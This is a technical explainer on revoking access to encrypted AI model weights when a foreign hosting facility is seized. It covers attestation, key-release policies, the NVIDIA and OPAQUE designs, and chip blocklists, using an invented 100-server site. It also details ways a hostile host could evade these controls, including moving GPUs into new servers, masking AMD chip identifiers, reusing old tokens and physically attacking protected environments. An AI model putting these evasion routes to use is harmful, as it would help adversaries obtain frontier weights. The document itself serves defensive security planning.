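# Revoking access to AI model weights hosted in a foreign facility: the actions a developer can take and the copies each one disables

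## Where copies of a hosted model exist and what unlocks each one

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a readable copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, so developers guard them closely. Faster responses, data-protection rules and government policy all favour serving customers in another country from machines located there, but those machines often belong to somebody else. A developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights before sending them and giving the decryption key only to hardware that proves it is in an approved state.

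The host, meaning whoever physically controls the facility, may turn against the developer. A government might seize the site, or the operating company might stop taking instructions. The host then has the building, chips, disks and power supply, while the developer has the keys it has not yet handed out and some help from the chip vendor, if the vendor is willing. How much the developer can do with these depends on which copies of the model exist at that moment, because different copies need different things before anyone can use them.

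### Frontier models on foreign soil

OpenAI runs recent models in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, eligible organisations can have the GPT-5.6 family run inside the country on GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. The UAE is one of three regions where OpenAI offers this, alongside the United States and Europe, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. OpenAI does not name the building or its operator, or mention weights. But a GPU cannot run a model without the weights in memory, so we can safely infer that copies are there.

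A much larger site is under construction in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster there, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026 and the Emirati AI company G42 among the partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026). The host and the state may therefore be hard to tell apart, though neither source suggests that a seizure is expected. Reuters also describes Iranian attacks as a more immediate threat to physical control. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and Reuters reports that Emirati officials are now likely to spread the wider campus over several sites.

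No public confirmation has turned up that OpenAI, or any other frontier developer, ties the keys for its foreign sites to proof from the hardware. OpenAI's statement on security for partner countries lists "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards", which would fit such a scheme but also many others. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out a detailed design, but a design paper is poor evidence of what Anthropic deploys.

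Google comes closest, selling one Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to run on the customer's premises on a server of fixed specification with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that isolated virtual machines and remote checks on their state protect both the model weights and customers' prompts. The checks need a constant internet connection. Google Cloud says that if the signal to Google stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. It does not describe how the server gets its decryption key, so the documentation is good evidence that Google checks remote hardware but weaker evidence that it releases the key only if the checks pass.

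Some on-premises copies of Gemini are probably outside the United States already. SC Media names three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese company KDDI among the early adopters, but doesn't say which of them have a live connection. Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers Gemini to its own clients, says the model can also run air-gapped, with no outside connection. An air-gapped site can't receive a key remotely from the developer, so whatever unlocks its weights must already be on the premises, or somebody must carry it in.

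### From power-on to readable weights

Model weights can be encrypted on disk, but they must be decrypted to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still too immature for AI models at this scale. A protected environment confines the decrypted weights to a virtual machine and a GPU session, whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the server, including its operating system and administrators.

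Processor makers have offered protected environments on CPUs for years, but on GPUs only recently. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) dates the first GPU with the feature, NVIDIA's H100, to July 2023, and reports no equivalent on-chip protection in the public documentation for rival accelerators. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that Google's TPUs lacked it. A developer that runs its models on several kinds of chip can therefore rely on protected environments for only some of its chips.

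When the host switches on a server, the virtual machine starts from an image that the developer has approved. The image contains the program that will load and run the model, but no secrets, since the host could take the image apart and find them. While the machine boots, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software. It then produces an attestation, a report of which chip, firmware and software are running, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer put into the chip. The report travels over the host's network, so the host can block it, but altering it would invalidate the signature.

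The attestation goes to the verifier, a service that compares the fingerprints with the developer's approved list and checks the signature against data from the chip vendor. If the verifier approves, the key broker can release a key, subject to the developer's key-release policy. This policy sets which chips, firmware, software and sites may receive a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give both jobs to a single key-management system. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a separate "key-release authority" does this work and by default does not administer the host machines. This separation is valuable in a seizure because the new host inherits the old operator's powers, which never included control of the keys.

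Two layers of keys are involved. The data key encrypts the weights themselves. The wrapping key encrypts the data key, and it normally stays inside the developer's key-management system. Write W for the weights, D for the data key and K for the wrapping key. The disk at the site then holds two encrypted items:

- E(D, W), the weights encrypted under the data key;
- E(K, D), the data key encrypted under the wrapping key.

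A server that has passed attestation sends E(K, D), which is D encrypted under K, to the developer's key-management system. The system uses K to recover D, then returns D in a form that only the server's protected environment can open. That environment uses D to decrypt the weights, passes them to the GPUs and starts serving. K never leaves the developer's system. If the developer withholds K, no more servers can obtain D this way, but a server that already has D does not need K again.

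All of this assumes that the host cannot reach the wrapping key, which depends on where the developer runs the key-management system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places. The most convenient is the hosting cloud company's own key service, under the developer's account, but an intruder with the developer's administrator password could edit a policy there to give himself decryption rights, and a hostile cloud company might not even need the password. The developer can instead run the system on its own machine elsewhere, which requires securing a network link and some difficult engineering. It can also run the system inside the protected environment at the site, so that the key never exists anywhere else.

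Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the top two of the five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of weight theft, effectively require an on-site key service. Such a service is a strong defence against a thief who breaks into the developer's systems, but it leaves the developer with nothing to withhold once the host controls the site. A developer worried about both dangers would have to choose between them, or make the on-site service depend on regular permission from outside.

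### What the host needs for each copy

A stored copy is a set of encrypted weights on disk, in a backup, or in a duplicate that the host has made. The files can reach the site inside the virtual machine's image, on attached storage, or through a download service that the server contacts after boot, according to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*. The developer should assume that the host has kept every file ever written to its disks, because no remote command can reliably erase an unplugged drive. The files are useless without the data key, which the host can try to get by starting an approved server while the key broker is still answering requests, or by gaining use of the wrapping key through an insider or a stolen account.

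The weights of a running copy are already decrypted inside a protected environment, so the host needs no further key to use them. It does need electricity and a way to send prompts that the serving software will accept. If the software requires credentials that only the developer issues, the host may have a working model that it cannot query. A host that can query the model gets its answers, but cannot read the weights, move them to another machine or retrain them, provided that the protection holds and the approved software has no function for doing so.

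An extracted copy consists of readable weights outside any protected environment, and it is by far the worst outcome for the developer. The host needs only suitable hardware to run it, with no key or attestation. As elsiejang1 points out, anyone who holds such a copy can remove the model's safety measures and adapt it for harmful uses.

To extract a copy, the host must defeat the protected environment or find a leak in it. NVIDIA does not claim that its product protects against physical attack, side channels (clues such as timing that betray what a chip is processing), flaws in the serving code, or a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Physical attack is the most serious of these here, because a host that has seized the building has time to open the servers. According to elsiejang1, the H100 has a further weakness because it protects its GPU memory with access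 controls but does not encrypt that memory while the chip runs.

Keys inside the facility can allow a stored copy to run without the developer's help. Each running server has held the data key in protected memory, at least for as long as decryption took. An on-site key service holds more keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention one version that keeps its keys only in encrypted memory and has to stay switched on, so cutting the power would presumably destroy them. NVIDIA also lets a server write weights to encrypted storage inside the virtual machine if policy allows, and that storage needs its own key. If the server can recover this key locally after a restart, it may never have to contact the developer again. The host can use any of these keys only if a local service still releases them to an approved server or if the host successfully attacks the hardware that holds them.

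The developer also controls the checkpoints, or saved versions of a model's weights, that it has not yet delivered. A commercial site receives new checkpoints regularly. When OpenAI launched processing inside the UAE, it offered only GPT-5.2 there, according to tbreak and OpenAI's help page. OpenAI later listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and its list now covers the whole GPT-5.6 family. To use an undelivered checkpoint, the host needs both the files and the key, and the developer holds both. This is the developer's strongest position, although withholding a checkpoint matters less if the host is satisfied with the model it already has.

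### The 100-server site

In an invented example, a developer has placed a 1-terabyte checkpoint at a foreign site with 100 servers. Each server has one CPU platform and eight GPUs (800 GPUs in all), and the eight GPUs can together hold the whole model in memory. Eighty servers are running the model and twenty are idle. The developer keeps the wrapping key and the key broker in its own country, with no key service at the site. The developer's next checkpoint is due in two months.

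On the day of the seizure, the host duplicates the encrypted files, which is easy to do. Copying a one-terabyte checkpoint over a single 100-gigabit-per-second network link takes 80 seconds if the disks can keep up, and one of the 15.36-terabyte drives in Google's certified server would hold fifteen such checkpoints. The developer cannot count the duplicates.

| What exists | At the 100-server site | What the host needs to use it |
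|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 80, one on each running server (640 GPUs) | Power, and prompts that the serving software accepts |
| Stored copies | The original files and an unknown number of duplicates | The data key, and a server to load the weights on |
| Keys inside the facility | Any data keys still in the memory of the 80 running servers | A successful attack on a protected environment |
| Extracted copies | None at the start | Suitable hardware |
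| Next checkpoint | Not at the site; due in two months | Both the files and a key for them |

The twenty idle servers hold no readable weights, but they are still approved hardware. If the developer does nothing, the host can start them normally, let them pass attestation, and have 100 running copies instead of 80.

The same four questions apply to each of the developer's possible responses. Can the developer take the action alone, or can only the chip vendor take it? How long does it take to issue and then to take effect at the site? Which copies in the table does it disable, and which can the host still use?

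## Withdrawing permission to release keys

The quickest response to a seizure is to change the key-release policy so that the key broker refuses requests it would previously have approved. The developer can do this without access to the site or the host's cooperation. The next time a server there starts and requests the data key, the broker refuses.

Two published designs describe this in some detail. NVIDIA has a reference architecture for running proprietary models on servers that customers control, with one edition for ordinary virtual machines and another for Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to the servers in a cluster. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in protected environments, released an open standard for the same purpose. The designs differ most on what should happen after a server has its key.

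### NVIDIA's exchange, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, from the Kubernetes edition, begins well before any server starts. The developer signs the software image, encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator of the servers register reference values, which are the fingerprints that a properly configured server should report. When somebody then starts the model, the exchange runs like this:

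1. Kubernetes picks a suitable server, and the program starts inside a protected environment there.
2. Software inside the environment requests the model's key from the key broker.
3. The environment obtains a nonce, a number that the verifier issues for one use only.
4. The environment produces an attestation that includes the nonce and covers the CPU, the GPU, the virtual machine, the program, its runtime policy and its identity.
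5. The broker and the verifier check the attestation against the reference values, the vendor's verification data and the developer's policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker sends the key into the environment over a secure channel.
7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept traffic.

The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old attestation. If the host resent one from last week, the verifier would reject it because it would contain last week's nonce. The verifier also rejects attestations that show unexpected firmware, an altered image, disabled security features or a GPU in the wrong state.

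A seized server would pass all of these checks, because a seizure changes the people in the building but not the chips, firmware or software. The developer therefore has to change the policy deliberately, and the change takes effect at the fifth step. The broker's role ends after the sixth step, and the exchange includes no way to recall a key that has been released.

The reference values are a possible weak point. Under NVIDIA's division of labour, the operator helps to register them, and in a seizure the operator may be working for the host. If the operator's account still worked, the host might use it to register the fingerprint of an image that it had modified to copy the weights onto an ordinary disk. The developer's own policy might reject that image, depending on how strictly it specifies the permitted ones. It would still be prudent for the developer to suspend the operator's account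 when it stops releasing keys.

### Emergency disablement and the startup test

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, also from the Kubernetes edition, has an entry for "emergency disablement", which is expected to stop "key release for approved or suspect workloads". Because this includes approved workloads, the developer can use it in a seizure to refuse keys to a server that has nothing technically wrong with it. Whoever uses it must record who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how recovery will be approved. The entry sets no time limit for any of this, and it does not mention servers that already hold a key.

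In the virtual-machine edition, NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the checks that an installation should pass before it handles real models. One of them tests the same idea. The model provider disables a model's key, and the installation passes if decryption fails during boot or startup and the "service does not run with stale access".

The phrase about stale access seems to mean only that a server cannot start after the developer disables its key, though read alone it could also mean that a running service must stop. NVIDIA tells testers to keep the broker's refusal, the identity of the key, the policy version and a startup error from the virtual machine. A tester could collect all of that by disabling the key and then trying to start a server. Testing a running copy would require disabling the key while the model was answering prompts and checking whether the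 answers stopped. An installation could therefore pass the documented test and keep serving for as long as its servers stayed on.

The same tests cover the complete loss of the key-management system. NVIDIA expects a server to "fail closed" in that case, meaning that it stops with an error instead of continuing without a key. A host therefore gains nothing at startup by disconnecting the server from the developer. As a crude fallback, the developer can also switch off the broker, but this would prevent servers at every other site that depends on it from starting.

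NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires an installation to log every attestation and key release without recording the keys, weights or customers' prompts. A developer that keeps this log out of the host's reach can look up which servers received a key before the cut-off, and so see how much it has already lost. The number of those servers is the maximum number of running copies, provided that the approved software cannot pass keys or weights between servers. Some operators might want software that can, since loading a model from a neighbouring server can be faster than loading it from storage. In a seizure, this feature would let the host load the model onto idle servers without contacting the broker.

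### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's standard puts the release conditions in a Weight Custody Manifest, a file that accompanies the model. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software fingerprints and hardware evidence that the key broker must receive. Both the model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker sign it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

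The exchange resembles NVIDIA's. The server requests a single-use challenge, which serves as the nonce, and returns an attestation tied to it. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the broker checks certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then seals the model's key to the server that made the request. The server includes the public key from a temporary pair in its attestation, and the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. A host that relayed an honest server's attestation from another machine would receive a key it could not decrypt.

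The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest to apply, so that a developer can withdraw permission by replacing the manifest. Without that record, the host could get the broker to accept an older, more permissive manifest whose signatures are still valid.

OPAQUE ships the standard as a developer preview, with a Python software kit and a public suite of 91 test cases. Help Net Security counts 32 tests at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The tests cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. Siddique reports that the reference software passed all 91, and calls the run a self-test, "not independent certification".

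The public example first presents the approved software fingerprint, and the broker releases a key. It then presents a different fingerprint, representing a modified server program, and the broker refuses because that fingerprint is not on the accepted list. But the key is a placeholder, the attestations are synthetic, and the broker and the server's software both run in one ordinary Python process. The wider test suite uses made-up certificate roots for its CPU evidence and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A pass is therefore good evidence that the reference code makes the right decisions about the inputs it receives, but not that a real GPU would protect the key from a hostile host.

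OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. It also said that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds let an outsider confirm that a program matches its published source, which is valuable when the policy depends on software fingerprints, but they provide little evidence that the system resists attack. The hardware runs are more relevant, but the only evidence for them so far is the company's own statement.

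The manifest goes further than NVIDIA's startup test in controlling access after a key is released. Siddique writes in an Agentic AI Foundation article that a running server must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and must stop serving and wipe its key if the authorisation lapses. Under this rule, withdrawing permission should eventually stop copies that are already running. Siddique cautions that each deployment has to connect the rule to the program that answers prompts and needs a suitable source of time. Siddique also warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has gone from memory. Whether running copies stop in practice therefore depends on how the developer built the serving software well before any seizure.

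Neither design can detect an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key, because the attacker can use the key to put a valid signature on a false attestation. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE refers readers to the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. Withdrawing permission altogether protects a developer better against this attack than relying on the checks, because the broker then refuses all requests, including those with forged attestations.

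### How finely a policy can cut

A developer that loses one site will not want to cut off its customers at the others. NVIDIA's change-control rules tie a release policy to fingerprints of the software image and the encrypted weights, and to the identity of the key. Its reference values also cover the GPU's state and the "target environment". A policy written in these terms can refuse to release keys for one software image, set of weights or environment and still release them for the others.

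| What the developer stops approving | What the host can no longer do | Effect on other sites |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Load any stored copy that needs that key | Sites that share the key cannot start servers |
| One model | Load that model, even where the policy lists several keys for it | Sites that use the model cannot start it |
| One software image | Start that image and receive a key | Sites that run the same image cannot start it |
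| One site | Start servers that the policy recognises as belonging to the site | None, if the rule identifies the site correctly |

A rule that refuses keys to one site is the hardest to write, because an attestation identifies chips and software but not the building they are in. A rule based on a network address would be weak, because the host controls the network and could route its requests through another country. The developer could instead list the chips it knows are at the site, but that is a separate action with its own difficulties.

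A neater method is to encrypt the weights with a different data key for each site, such as D<sub>A</sub> for site A and D<sub>B</sub> for site B. If the host seizes site A, the developer disables D<sub>A</sub>, and site B keeps running. The host's copies are all encrypted under D<sub>A</sub>, so they stay useless even if the host moves them to approved servers elsewhere. To use the weights again, the host would need both site B's encrypted files and a release of D<sub>B</sub>. The developer has to store an extra encrypted version of the checkpoint for every site, which is a modest requirement for files of this size. It also has to encrypt each version before delivery, because it cannot re-encrypt files that the host already has.

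A developer's control over key release also depends on how the policy identifies software. The online guide *Key Release* grades brokers by how strictly they check a request. The weakest accept a password, a network location or an operator's approval without checking any attestation. A host that inherits the operator's credentials could use them to have such a broker release the key to an unprotected machine, and would then have an extracted copy. Other brokers approve anything that carries the developer's signature, so they cannot easily reject one bad version without rejecting everything else signed with the same key, unless the developer adds a list of exceptions. The strictest brokers in the guide require an exact software fingerprint and tie each release to the session that requested it.

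An exact fingerprint proves only that the server is running the program the developer approved. If that program includes a function that can export the weights, the host may be able to use it after passing every check. Siddique makes this point about OPAQUE's manifest, and it applies equally to NVIDIA's design. A developer that discovers such a function can stop approving the program, but any server already running it has the key.

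### Approvals issued before the change

In some systems the verifier and the broker are separate services. The verifier checks the attestation and issues a signed token, which the server then presents to the broker. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes tokens from one commercial service for running models in protected environments. Each token identifies the environment, the policy that the verifier applied and the time of the check. Cohere offers these tokens to customers as audit evidence, so they illustrate what a token can record, but not how a broker for model weights would use one.

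A token records a decision made under the verifier's policy at the time it was issued. If the developer later tightens that policy, a broker that checks only the signature and expiry time will still accept existing tokens. In the worst case, the verifier issues a token just before the change, and the broker accepts it for almost its full lifetime after the change. With a one-hour lifetime, an emergency stop might not take full effect for nearly an hour.

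The developer can avoid the delay by making the change at the broker. If it disables the key there, the broker cannot release it, regardless of the token's age. NVIDIA's acceptance test uses this method: the model provider disables a key, and the expected evidence is a refusal by the key-release service. In a well-built system, the host should also get little use from old tokens. If each token is tied to one session, a server that restarts begins a new session and needs a new token. Long token lifetimes are most dangerous when the broker does not check the session, because the host can then save a token from one start and use it at another.

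Before signing a hosting contract, a developer should find out how long its system's tokens last and whether the broker checks the current policy each time it releases a key. A long token lifetime may be sensible for everyday use, since it lets servers start during a brief verifier outage. It becomes a problem when the developer assumes that a change to the verifier's policy will take effect immediately.

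### Who runs the broker

All of this relies on the broker obeying the developer. If the host runs the broker, it can keep the old policy in force even after the policy changes in the developer's records. The host might also alter the policy to approve a program that exports the weights.

*Key Release* sorts common arrangements by who verifies. The cloud company verifies when the user relies on the built-in services of Azure or Google Cloud. With Trustee, an open-source verifier and broker from the Confidential Containers project, the user runs the service on its own infrastructure. According to the guide, the cloud companies' services are a reasonable choice for many users, but insufficient if the cloud company might itself act against the user. For a foreign deployment, the developer also has to consider which governments can give the cloud company orders. A broker in the developer's own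 country may be safe even if a cloud company runs it, so long as the host's government has little power over that company. A broker owned by a firm in the host country lacks this protection, even if the firm's staff are honest.

Corvex, an American company that rents out AI infrastructure, sells a version in which the model's developer verifies the hardware before releasing any key. Corvex says in its announcement that the host never possesses the keys (Corvex, 2026). This is a vendor's description of a product in early availability, but the design would leave the developer with control over key release if the facility were seized.

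A developer can also hand verification to a third company. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that the company's encrypted service uses Intel Trust Authority to check attestations. An outside verifier is useful because the host cannot change its decisions, but it does not determine who controls the keys. A hostile key broker can ignore the verifier and release any keys it holds, so an independent verifier adds little protection if the host holds the keys.

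OPAQUE's manifest names the custodian as a separate party. In an ordinary commercial deal, the custodian might be the customer's cloud provider, which could be convenient. In a seizure, however, that provider could be under the host's orders, and the developer could not be sure that the provider's broker would still honour a withdrawal. If a replacement manifest needs both parties' signatures, a hostile custodian could also refuse to sign it, so the developer would need a right to withdraw permission without the custodian's consent.

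An on-site copy of the key has the same effect as a hostile broker. Once the host disconnects the building, an on-site key service like the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe cannot receive the developer's new policy and continues under the old one. A backup broker in a nearby city would be just as bad if the host's government could reach it. NVIDIA requires installations to keep model keys out of any storage that the host can see and out of the ordinary tools for managing virtual machines. This protects against casual copying, but it does not stop a local service from performing its intended function of releasing keys to approved servers.

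### Cutting off the 100-server site

The developer in the invented example has the simplest case because its broker is at home and there is no key service in the building. When it learns of the seizure, it disables the site's data key at the broker. The twenty idle servers can then start but cannot decrypt the weights, and any new servers the host brings in cannot decrypt its duplicates. The eighty running servers already have the weights in memory, so they continue to answer prompts unless the developer has built in something like OPAQUE's renewal rule. If any of the eighty restarts, it can no longer decrypt the weights either.

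Withdrawing permission should take minutes, and it applies to the next request that reaches the broker. Finding out about the seizure and deciding to act takes longer. Suppose the host needs ten minutes to boot a server and pass attestation, and starts all twenty at once. If the developer withdraws permission within those ten minutes, the host has 80 running copies. If the developer does so after an hour, the host has 100.

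The broker releases each key before loading begins, so slow loading would not give the developer more time to withdraw permission. Loading twenty servers over a single network link takes about 27 minutes, at 80 seconds a copy, but a host that gets all twenty keys in the first ten minutes can finish loading even if the developer then withdraws permission. The developer should therefore decide beforehand what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and make sure that someone with the authority to order one is always on duty.

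The developer can set a low threshold for disabling the key, because the action is easy to undo. Suppose the developer loses contact with the site for two days, disables the key, and later learns that the cause was a damaged cable. If six of the site's 80 servers restart while the key is disabled, they stay down, and capacity falls by 7.5 percent to 74 servers. Once the developer re-enables the key, the six servers fetch it and load the files they already have, so customers have had only a partial outage. If the developer had destroyed the wrapping key instead, it might have had to deliver the model again.

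Because permission is easy to restore, the host may try to pressure or trick the developer into restoring it. A government that has seized the site may also be holding some of the developer's local employees, or may offer convincing assurances that everything is back to normal. NVIDIA's requirement to record how recovery is approved is a sensible start. The developer could go further and require two people outside the host's country to agree before the broker releases another key.

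## Blocking individual chips

Disabling a key affects every server that needs it, including those the developer still trusts. To block only specific chips, the developer can give the verifier a list of them and have it reject any attestation from a chip on the list. The verifier still needs the vendor's data to confirm that a chip is genuine, but the developer controls the list and can change it without anyone's approval. Once the developer knows which chips to block, adding them to the list takes effect as quickly as disabling a key.

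Blocking individual chips requires each chip to have an identifier that the host cannot alter. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all provide one, though they put it in different places.

### Where each identifier appears

An Intel server has a provisioning certificate, signed by Intel, for the key that the server's attestations depend on. Intel (2020) requires every such certificate to contain a 16-byte Platform Provisioning ID, or PPID, which stays the same when the firmware changes. According to Intel's documentation for its registration service, a server with several processors registers as one platform and receives one PPID, so the developer lists servers rather than individual processors. A host might be able to evade the block by rebuilding servers with different combinations of seized processors, if Intel's service then gave each rebuilt server a new PPID. A developer that plans to rely on PPIDs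 should test this on its own hardware first.

AMD puts the identifier in the attestation report itself. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) reserves a 64-byte field in the report for a value unique to the chip. The chip signs the report with its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), and the certificate for that key repeats the identifier under the name hwID. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), hwID is 64 bytes long on Milan and Genoa server chips and 8 bytes long from the Turin generation onwards. The report field is always 64 bytes, so the verifier has to allow for the difference when comparing them.

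*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports from NVIDIA's patents that manufacturing burns a unique and permanent identity key into each GPU. Each GPU's attestation comes with a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA. After checking that chain, NVIDIA's verification software reports a set of claims about each GPU, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists. They include a "ueid", or Universal Entity Id. NVIDIA does not explain how the ueid relates to the device certificate, so it would be sensible to confirm that a GPU keeps the same ueid after a firmware update. Version 1.0 of the claims also included the GPU's UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 do not, so a list of UUIDs would stop matching anything once the developer upgraded to either of them.

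| Hardware | Identifier to list | Where the verifier finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU platform | PPID (16 bytes) | Provisioning certificate |
| AMD CPU | Chip identifier (64 bytes, or 8 in newer certificates) | Attestation report and VCEK certificate |
| NVIDIA GPU | ueid | Claims produced from the GPU's report and certificates |

AMD certificate serial numbers are unsuitable for a list because every VCEK certificate has a serial number of zero, so the list would match either all of these chips or none. Keys are also a poor choice. Both Intel and AMD derive a different key for each firmware level, so a chip whose old key was on the list could return with a new key and pass. On AMD machines, the host can even choose which level the signing key reflects, up to the one installed.

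### Masked identifiers and provider keys

AMD's MaskChipId setting fills the identifier field in the report with zeros, and the developer should assume that a hostile host can turn it on. Zeros match no entry on a list of refused chips, so a verifier that checks only this field would let the chip through. The verifier should read hwID from the VCEK certificate instead. It normally uses the identifier in the report to fetch that certificate from AMD, so when the identifier is masked, the server would have to supply the certificate. The host cannot forge the certificate, and if the host withholds it, the verifier cannot check the report's signature and should refuse the request.

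A second setting, MaskChipKey, makes the chip leave its reports unsigned. A host can't use this setting to get a key, because any competent verifier rejects unsigned reports.

Individual chips are harder to block when they use AMD's provider-level key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a seed that belongs to one cloud company, and the company loads it onto its machines as a substitute for the chip's own key. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that the certificate names the cloud company and has no hwID. The software in the protected environment can normally choose which of the two keys signs its report, but the host can disable the chip's own key when it launches the virtual machine.

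| AMD configuration | What a list can match |
|---|---|
| Chip's own key, identifier visible | The chip, from the report or the certificate |
| Chip's own key, identifier masked | The chip, from the certificate only |
| Provider key, identifier visible | The chip, from the report only |
| Provider key, identifier masked | The cloud company |

In the last configuration, the developer cannot block a single machine. Refusing the cloud company by name also cuts off its other sites that use the provider key, perhaps in countries where nothing has gone wrong. Ruling this configuration out before delivering any weights is much better. The report includes which key signed it, so the verifier can require the chip's own key without having to trust the host. A cloud company that normally uses the provider key would have to agree to this, most obviously in the hosting contract.

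### Moving the GPUs

A GPU can run in protected mode only with a CPU that is also in protected mode, but it is not tied to a particular CPU. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who reassigns a GPU to another virtual machine or physically removes it. A blocklist that covers only CPUs or only GPUs is therefore easy to get around.

In the invented example, the twenty idle servers hold 160 of the site's 800 GPUs. Suppose the developer lists all 100 CPU platforms but overlooks the GPUs and leaves the site's data key enabled. The host buys twenty new servers without GPUs, which are far easier to obtain than GPUs, installs the 160 idle GPUs in them, and copies over the encrypted files.

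Each new server presents an unlisted CPU and eight genuine GPUs. The verifier approves the server, the broker releases the key, and the host has 100 running copies, as many as if the developer had done nothing. The host could also move the other 640 GPUs, but it would have to shut down a running copy for each new copy it started.

If the developer lists only the GPUs, the host could instead buy 160 new ones, put them in the twenty idle servers, and again reach 100 copies. This would cost more, but a government might well be able to afford it.

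The developer should therefore list both CPU platforms and GPUs, and refuse a request if the machine's CPU platform or any of its GPUs is on the list. It also needs to check them in the same request. If the broker accepted separate CPU and GPU tokens with nothing to connect them, the host could combine a token from an unlisted CPU with one from unlisted GPUs in a different machine.

According to Intel (2026), its attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can already issue a single token that covers one protected virtual machine and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs, which is enough for each server in the example. The token has a separate entry for every GPU, including its ueid, and a policy can read all the entries. The token also has one overall pass-or-fail result, which Intel recommends as the main field to check. A blocked GPU would still pass that check because it is genuine and correctly configured,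 so the developer's policy has to compare each GPU's ueid with the list. The entries' labels, such as "GPU-0", can't be used to identify a chip because they only number the GPUs within a request.

Even in Intel's combined request, the client software collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately. The approved software image should therefore check that the GPUs are the ones listed in the token before it loads the weights onto them.

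Even a few GPUs missing from the list can let the host run more copies, because it can gather them into the same servers. If technicians have replaced 24 of the 800 GPUs (3 percent) since the developer compiled its list, the host could put the 24 replacements into three new servers and start three more copies. The developer's log of past attestations is a good source for the list, though it won't include spare parts that have never requested a key.

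### Refused chips or permitted chips

The list described so far blocks only the chips it names, so the host can get around it by buying more. If the host bought ten complete servers on the open market, with 80 GPUs in total, none of those chips would be on the list. The host could load the servers with duplicated files and have ten more running copies, even if the developer had listed every chip in the seized building.

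The developer can instead list the permitted chips, so that the verifier refuses all others. This would stop the ten new servers, and also the seized GPUs if they were moved into new servers, because the new CPUs would not be on the list. It is also safer with AMD's masking, because a row of zeros is not a permitted identifier. However, the site's own chips are on the list from the start, so the developer still has to remove them after a seizure, or the twenty idle servers will start as usual.

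The developer has to update a list of permitted chips whenever GPUs are replaced. One unlisted GPU disqualifies a server, so if ten GPUs fail in one month, each in a different server, and technicians replace them, ten servers (a tenth of the site) will be unable to load the model after their next restart until the developer adds the replacements to the list. Mistakes in the list therefore interrupt service to customers. For frontier weights at a site the developer doesn't control, that seems clearly preferable to letting the host start extra copies, which can happen when there is a mistake in a list of refused chips.

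The developer also has to decide whose reports of replacement parts to trust. The operator knows which parts have changed, but an operator secretly working for the host could submit identifiers for chips it bought elsewhere. One defence is to accept only parts that the developer or the hardware supplier identified before delivery. Another is to keep the approved list at 100 platforms and 800 GPUs, so that adding a chip requires removing another. Neither defence would catch a false attestation signed with a key copied from a chip that the developer still trusts.

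### When blocking chips is worth doing

Whichever list the developer uses, it affects only future key requests to that developer's verifier. Like disabling a key, it does not stop running copies or revoke keys already delivered. Other developers have their own verifiers, so the host can load their models onto the same chips unless those developers also block the chips or the vendor revokes the chips' certificates.

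If the host has taken the whole site and the site has its own data key, the developer can disable that key to shut out every chip there without needing a list of them. Blocking individual chips as well adds almost nothing.

Blocking is more useful when only some of the hardware is suspect. Suppose thieves take ten of the 100 servers and the operator is still cooperating. The stolen servers lost their running copies when the thieves unplugged them, but they are still approved hardware, and their disks may hold the encrypted weights. The developer can block their ten CPU platforms and 80 GPUs, and the other 90 servers can still restart normally. If the developer disabled the site's key instead, each of those 90 would run only until its next restart.

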